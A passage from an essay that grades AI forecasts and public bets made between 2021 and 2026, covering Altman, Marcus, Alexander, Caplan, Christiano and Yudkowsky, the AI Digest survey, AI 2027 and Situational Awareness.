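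By the end of the five years, in March 2026, programs did both. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Americans using ChatGPT to organise medical information and explain jargon. One woman in San Francisco entered her mother's symptoms after a sudden loss of vision, and ChatGPT gave her a clear warning. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, so the example shows that ChatGPT gives medical advice but not that the advice is usually good. Brooks mentions lawyers and judges who have used language models to write briefs and opinions, some of which cited cases the models had made up.

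Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, marks Altman's forecast as wrong. Its page *Sam Altman* argues that no system does this work reliably, at a professional standard, without human oversight, but Altman's sentence doesn't mention a professional standard or the absence of oversight. The site also sets the deadline too early, at 2025, and counts the lack of progress on assembly lines against him, although that part of the forecast isn't due until 2031.

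A program that reads a contract and points out an unusual clause has the ability Altman described, so he was right about that, though we can't grade the phrase "can think". He made no forecast about whether a law firm may send the result to a client unchecked, which depends on who is responsible for mistakes. Anyone who read the essay as predicting that programs would replace doctors and lawyers by 2026 would have been wrong.

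Altman's forecast was also fairly bold for 2021. A year later, the median forecast among AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey was that AI would answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert by 2027, a year after his deadline.

The part about assembly lines will be harder to grade, because conventional robots already do a lot of repetitive factory work. Brooks predicted in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Both forecasts could come true if factories give robots only tasks that need little dexterity.

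### Jobs and productivity

Altman also expected power to shift from labour to capital, according to a longer extract of the essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He gave no date or measure for this, so we can't grade it. Economists who wrote about AI two years later gave many more numbers, but few with firm deadlines.

The best-known figure came from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. They estimated the share of tasks AI could do in each occupation and added up the shares. Four people who could each hand over a quarter of their work therefore count as one job, even if all four remain employed. The figure measures exposure, though some people took it as a prediction of 300 million redundancies. It also had no target date.

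Briggs and Kodnani's economic forecasts are easier to grade in principle. They thought AI could raise the world's annual output by 7% over ten years. They also thought it could add almost 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth in American labour productivity for ten years, which would make output per hour about 16% higher than otherwise (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). But the productivity forecast's ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so it can't be graded before the mid-2030s. For now, we can only check whether the first steps towards such an effect have happened.

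Individuals adopted AI quickly. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, and in October 2025 Altman said it had 800 million weekly users.

Firms adopted AI more slowly, at least by official figures. When the US Census Bureau asked firms in September 2023 whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7% said yes, and by mid-2025 about 9% did. The reported share jumped when the Bureau later asked about AI in any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping. The new wording caused that jump, so combining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

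Effects on pay and employment are harder to find. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to administrative records. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work.

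These results are compatible. If companies keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners, average earnings can stay the same while young people find it harder to get started. The studies also cover different countries, and AI's effect is difficult to separate from other causes of weak hiring. Neither result confirms or refutes Goldman Sachs's forecast, which was about productivity over a decade.

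### Why chatbots spread faster than robotaxis

People can start using a chatbot within minutes, on a phone they already own and usually without asking anyone's permission. If an answer is bad, they can ignore it or ask again, so a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

A driverless car has to make correct decisions as it drives. Musk said in 2017 that people wouldn't be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. At that rate, Waymo, which now provides about 51,000 rides a day in California, would have about 51 crashes there every day.

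This also suggests how a forecaster could keep predicting for a decade that success was a year away. A car that fails on one trip in 100 seems nearly finished to someone taking a test ride. If its developers halve the failure rate every year, they still need almost seven years to get it down to one trip in 10,000.

Developers can start a service sooner if people help the cars with rare problems, but those people can fall behind and have to be paid. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were dark, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. A taxi driver would do this as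 part of the job, so removing the driver saves the company less than it might seem.

Companies also need permission from regulators. California's rules still require a monitor in Tesla's robotaxis. Federal regulators sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, its two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Even companies with permission don't always expand steadily. Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

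Finally, a robotaxi company has to buy, charge and clean a car for every few passengers it carries at once. This cost probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. Tesla's Cybercab fleet in Austin grew from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month, and Waymo added nine cities in eight months. Most of the delay came earlier, while developers were making the cars reliable enough to run without a driver.

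A lawyer can already ask a chatbot to read a contract, then check its answer before using it. A firm that wants to skip this check faces much the same problem as a robotaxi company, because it needs to know how often the program makes rare but serious mistakes and who will be responsible for them.

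## Sceptics' predictions and public bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, had been warning about AI's rare but serious mistakes since long before chatbots became popular. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), he argued that deep learning, which trains neural networks on large numbers of examples, was good enough for tagging photos, where errors matter little, but not for driving or radiology. He also made several predictions about the technology.

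| Marcus's claim in March 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Scaling may already be near diminishing returns | Wrong about the next few years |
| Scaling falters on reasoning and common sense | Wrong |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | False statements are still a problem |
| Predicting words better isn't the same as understanding | No agreed test |
| Neural networks should be combined with symbolic methods | Partly right |

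Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" cited findings by DeepMind and Google researchers that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on some measures. Less than four months after the essay, Minerva broke the record on the MATH benchmark by more than 40 points. A year after the essay, GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3 on tests of knowledge and common sense. A reader of Marcus's newsletter cited GPT-4 in objecting to the essay's title.

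Marcus had hedged by writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits", but anyone who planned around the essay would have expected far less progress than occurred. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and reliable as a person. The essay does discuss AGI, but its warning about diminishing returns concerned models that already existed. That warning proved wrong, and his later description omits it. His claim about AGI hasn't been disproved, but it is hard to test because developers never relied on scaling alone. They also changed how they trained models and gave them tools.

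Some of those tools are symbolic: they apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. Marcus cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by three to one. In 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code easily beat the official MATH record. But the network had learned to write that code through ordinary deep learning, and by January 2025 the best model scored above 90% under rules that banned calculators. Symbolic tools helped, as Marcus expected, but neural networks got much further in mathematics without them than his essay suggested.

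His complaint about reliability has held up best. In 2022 he pointed to text from an OpenAI model claiming that eating a sock helps the brain after meditation. Lawyers have since filed briefs citing nonexistent court cases generated by language models.

### Five tests for 2029

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

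- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

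Musk would win the bet Marcus offered him if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk still hadn't replied. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. This requirement fits the idea of general intelligence, but it makes the tests harder to pass, and anyone who had accepted the original terms could have objected.

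Marcus's tests have no official result yet. Current models attempt all of them except cooking, so the outcome may depend on how strictly a judge reads "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary". Few human programmers could guarantee 10,000 lines of bug-free code, for example. Marcus seems most likely to be right about the cooking test, because it requires a robot that can work in unfamiliar kitchens. A forecast shown beside Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 97% chance that AI would pass more than two of his tests before 2030.

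Marcus reused the other four tests in December 2024 in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet also makes the proof test more precise by requiring the AI to convert proofs from 20 papers and get all 20 right. Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so Brundage needs at least one of those even if AI can do the other seven.

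In the same letter to Musk, Marcus "absolutely" guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't ship cars that could drive themselves anywhere in 2022 or 2023, and he was right.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *My Bet*, Alexander expected such mistakes to "go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought that the program lacked any real model of the world and that truly solving the problem would require something close to human-level AI.

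They bet $100 at even odds. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would make ten pictures for each of five descriptions. One described a library scene in the style of stained glass, where a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

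| Date | Image generator | Descriptions it got right | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same pictures | 1 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

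In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen could not be used to generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. He withdrew the claim after readers protested and Surge's staff accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. The faults in the other pictures included a bell on a llama's tail that looked more like a globe and a basketball that was meant to be red but looked closer to orange.

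Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus users gave a 90% chance that an image generator would satisfy Surge's founder in 2023. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.81. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o later drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt.

Alexander won clearly, but his original guess of a few months was wrong. In January 2024, a year and a half after the bet began, Surge still counted only two of the five descriptions as right. Vitor also had some reason to doubt Alexander's judgment. According to Vitor, Alexander had expected language models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, but Minerva, one of the largest at that time, had 540 billion.

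The ten-picture rule made the bet easier to win than it looks. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter, apparently Vitor, said he realised this soon after making the bet. If an image generator draws each scene correctly one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five descriptions.

Marcus accepted the result but objected to Alexander's opening claim that AI had been expected to "master" composition. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that developers could have trained on descriptions that had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times. But he reported that it correctly drew a new scene, a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee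 with a basketball on top. Memorised answers therefore can't explain all the improvement. Marcus predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Caplan's economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In January 2023 Caplan accepted a $500 bet at even odds with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

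Caplan reasoned in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. Two months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam on which ChatGPT had got a D. That was an A and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the first attempt, so he gave it a newer exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that it scored 74 out of 90, well above the 50 needed for an A.

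In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As on six exams is 11% (7/64), so he had good reason to take the bet. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%. That implies AI has about a 90% chance of an A on each exam. He didn't concede, and the bet formally runs until 2029.

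Caplan admitted that base rates had led him to a wrong prediction, but someone who used them for every technology could still get an excellent score. If a forecaster gives each of 20 inventions a 5% chance of living up to its promise and only the most important one does, the average Brier score is about 0.05, even though the forecaster was badly wrong about that invention.

### Two low forecasts for the Olympiad

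Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In late 2021 they looked for a question that would be settled before the world changed drastically, and found only one on which they clearly differed. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, but they bet no money on it.

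In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if AI won gold, because log₂(16/8) = 1. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had predicted. Yudkowsky's forecast has a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, where lower is better. The superforecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse than both. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem, and none of the gold-level systems of 2025 solved that year's last problem.

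The deadline was ambiguous because both men had mentioned the end of 2025, while the rules they adopted required a system built before the contest. In comments copied in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano worried that developers might adjust a system after seeing the problems. When OpenAI announced its result, one reader doubted that it met the terms. The prediction market on the question eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

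Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. But he thought the question offered little evidence about whether AI generally improves smoothly, since there was almost no earlier trend in theorem proving to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky had also each spent only a few hours thinking about the question.

### A bet against short timelines

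In April 2022, nine months before his bet with Caplan, Barnett bet on slow progress. A writer on the forum LessWrong had claimed that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by 1 January 2026:

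- a score above 80% in every MMLU subject
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on hard programming problems
- gold at the Olympiad
- a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, or one on hardware costing $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost anyway, because AI had met the MATH and Olympiad conditions by July 2025. The robot and Tesla conditions were still unmet when a reader reviewed the list that year.

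In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett later said that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extending past trends would have shown that he was likely to lose. But he had never thought that high test scores meant AI was about to transform the economy, so losing didn't refute his longer-term view.

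The offer was also a poor test of the claim that had provoked it. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a second version, with a deadline of 2030, in which an opponent would win $1,000 or lose $3,000. Accepting made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the seven things would happen, so a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably refuse.

### Early dates that failed

Some optimists named dates for AGI that have passed. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist by about the end of 2025. Marcus and an investor offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. "Smarter" has no agreed measure, but Musk was wrong in any ordinary sense of the word. The best systems of 2025 failed to solve a problem written for secondary-school students, and a leading model of 2026 was still slow at Pokémon Red.

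In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton mistakenly said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. By March 2022, Marcus wrote, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. That doesn't settle whether AI could read scans better, but researchers had by then concluded that the task was harder than it looked.

### How much a bet can prove

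Written terms limit how far people can reinterpret a prediction afterwards. Without them, Alexander could have kept claiming he had won in three months. A fixed bet also gave Caplan and Barnett a reason to say publicly how much they had changed their minds.

Being wrong usually cost little, though. Vitor lost $100. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity and Brundage $20,000 whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. At face value, Brundage's odds imply that he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000), but they are weak evidence of his confidence because he will donate the money either way.

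A bet's result also depends on who accepts it. Alexander beat a commenter Marcus had never heard of, and Marcus had not taken part because he thought the test was too narrow. Barnett bet on slow progress against LessWrong readers and on fast progress against Caplan, partly because he had changed his mind in between. He lost to the LessWrong readers and will probably beat Caplan, but these results are as much evidence about his opponents' judgment as about his own.

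People who expect AI to kill everyone have a further problem with betting, since they couldn't spend their winnings. Caplan's solution is to pay them in advance. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he gives Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Ignoring any interest he could earn, Colburn should expect to gain only if he puts the chance of the end above 50%. Someone who puts it at 20% would be very worried about AI but should still turn the bet down.

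## Whether forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 were better

By late 2024, forecasters had several years of mistakes to learn from, and they had mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, gives some idea of whether they improved. In the survey, reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people predicted what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. During those weeks, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model than o1.

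### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI graded the answers with the survey's organisers. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Record first shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
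| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches an expert engineer's solution.

These errors are much smaller than the worst of 2021, when the Hypermind crowd foresaw only about 6 of the 43 points that the MATH record gained over the next nine months. The 2025 respondents did worst on Cybench, but still foresaw 27 of the 47 points gained. They might have done better if the organisers, who told them the record was 35%, had known that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. If the respondents had predicted the same 27-point gain from 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, with half the error.

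The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because the organisers pooled two sets of answers whose errors nearly cancelled out. Some people answered before OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 24%, twelve times the previous record, and their median was about 30 points too low. The others answered after the announcement, and their median was about 10 points too high.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it. The ranges were therefore almost perfectly calibrated, though five results from one year can't show that future ranges will be.

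Respondents did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold, and tripling even the true starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

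They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI changed its rating system during the year, and Binksmith and colleagues had said in May that this would make the weapons question impossible to settle. Without that question, the average is 0.14.

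### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has been running a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's forecasts imply much slower progress than the heads of AI companies have warned of.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute had found the same error in its 2022 tournament.

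The score is weak evidence because the test set, as a reader pointed out, had only 15 problems, so each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares more of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table uses his figures.

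| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Grading forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimates easier to find, because we can't know that a predicted record was too high until the deadline. The question about work tasks doesn't have this problem because its deadline had passed, and that forecast was also too low.

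Panellists and AI researchers both seem to have been far too cautious about mathematics. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve one in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, but checking the result could take years.

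### How fast the world is moving compared with *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, for example, something the scenario predicted for six months after publication would take twelve months.

The project graded 15 quantitative predictions, averaged the results within categories such as compute and revenue, and then averaged the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75–84%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which mostly grew as expected. The project preferred the lower figures because it was more confident about how much compute companies would have than about what AI would be able to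 do with it. That reason is sensible, but the choice of method makes a large difference to the grade.

The lowest-scoring category was AI's effect on the speed of AI research, at 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The authors then concluded that AI was speeding up research at the end of 2025 only about as much as they had assumed it was at the start of the year. The low grade so reflects a bad estimate of the starting point more than slow progress since, which the authors say arguably makes it too harsh.

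An error in a published graph also affects the results. AI's performance on long programming tasks improved at 66% of the pace shown in the original graph, but at 104% of the pace shown in a corrected version.

The other results were mixed. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified record of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The project also believes that no leading company trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

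The project also used the percentage to revise its dates. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automating programming to far surpassing people during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing and research staff to slow, which moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

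By mid-2026 the authors thought 75% was closer to the truth, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario by then. Todd says *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, the scenario was too fast, whereas Kokotajlo's 2021 technical forecasts had mostly been too slow.

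### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions as of June 2026, rating three as on track, one as wrong, and four as undecided. According to the scorecard, AI probably wrote more than 30% of its text and helped gather the evidence. The scorecard gets at least one figure wrong. It reports that AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but the survey's date was 2047.

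Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, with more computing and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. In a 2025 audit, Nathan Delisle found this roughly right. If anything, the forecast was slightly low, because Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress multiply to 15-fold. Capital expenditure has also grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

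The scorecard puts revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, citing spring figures of more than $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic. By Todd's account, however, the two companies together passed $100 billion in July. Neither had reached that level alone, so whether Aschenbrenner was right now depends on whether the forecast is judged against one company's revenue or the combined total.

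Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was on open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected them to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, but the scorecard puts models such as DeepSeek V4 only three to six months behind the best closed ones. A reader objected that the gap was much larger. The grader conceded that the best models are still closed. But Aschenbrenner wanted governments to protect AI companies' secrets to keep rivals from catching up. If rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy delays them much less than he hoped.

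### Why the 2025 survey did better

The survey may have done better because its respondents had to look only about a year ahead. Someone who expects revenue to triple each year when it grows 4.8-fold will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about four after three years. Comparing the survey with Cotra's forecasts for the 2050s would therefore be unfair. But the short horizon can't explain why the survey did so much better than Hypermind's forecasters, who were predicting only nine months ahead in 2021. The expert panel was also looking about a year ahead when it underestimated AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro.

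The choice of respondents probably mattered more. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so they were clearly a self-selected group. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time gave 2042. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents also thought there was more than a 10% chance that such a system would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

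FrontierMath allows a rough comparison with the expert panel. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a record of 32% by the end of 2026. More than six months earlier, the AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. They may have started from a higher number, since OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, whereas Epoch AI's own tests gave about 19%. But that difference is too small to explain why the panellists expected less progress by a date one year later.

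Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than the others, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Public predictions by individuals were often much too optimistic. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about that year, nine of which overestimated progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One forecaster expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the highest score by the end of the year was 37.2%. Taylor points out that people who make notable near-term predictions usually do so because they expect something impressive.

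The survey's median avoided such extremes, but its respondents still tended to expect fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. If it had slowed, the same forecasts would have been much too high. We need results from a slower year to tell whether the respondents judged well or had a bias that happened to match what occurred.

There is less evidence that forecasters learned from past mistakes. On FrontierMath, the respondents raised their forecasts only after o3 had broken the record, so they were responding more to the new result than to earlier errors. Todd says he made two mistakes in early 2025 and had corrected them by the end of the year. He had expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again. He had also treated benchmark gains as if they came in equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% may be followed by one from 10% to 20%. He says his later forecasts have been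 more accurate, but several aren't due yet.

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her forecasts for the following year were too cautious. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five with about a 20% chance, which implies that AI should do about five of the ten. In August, with more than four months left, she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI had already done roughly four, two of them doubtful. AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but was not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She concluded that progress was 30–50% faster than she had predicted, although several people had told her in January that she was too optimistic.

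The State of AI Report marks two of the ten predictions from its 2025 edition as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Its 2020 to 2022 editions did better, with 14 of 25 right. Ten predictions are too few to show that skill declined, and many of them concern particular business or political events, but they give no sign that years of public grading have made the report's forecasts more accurate.
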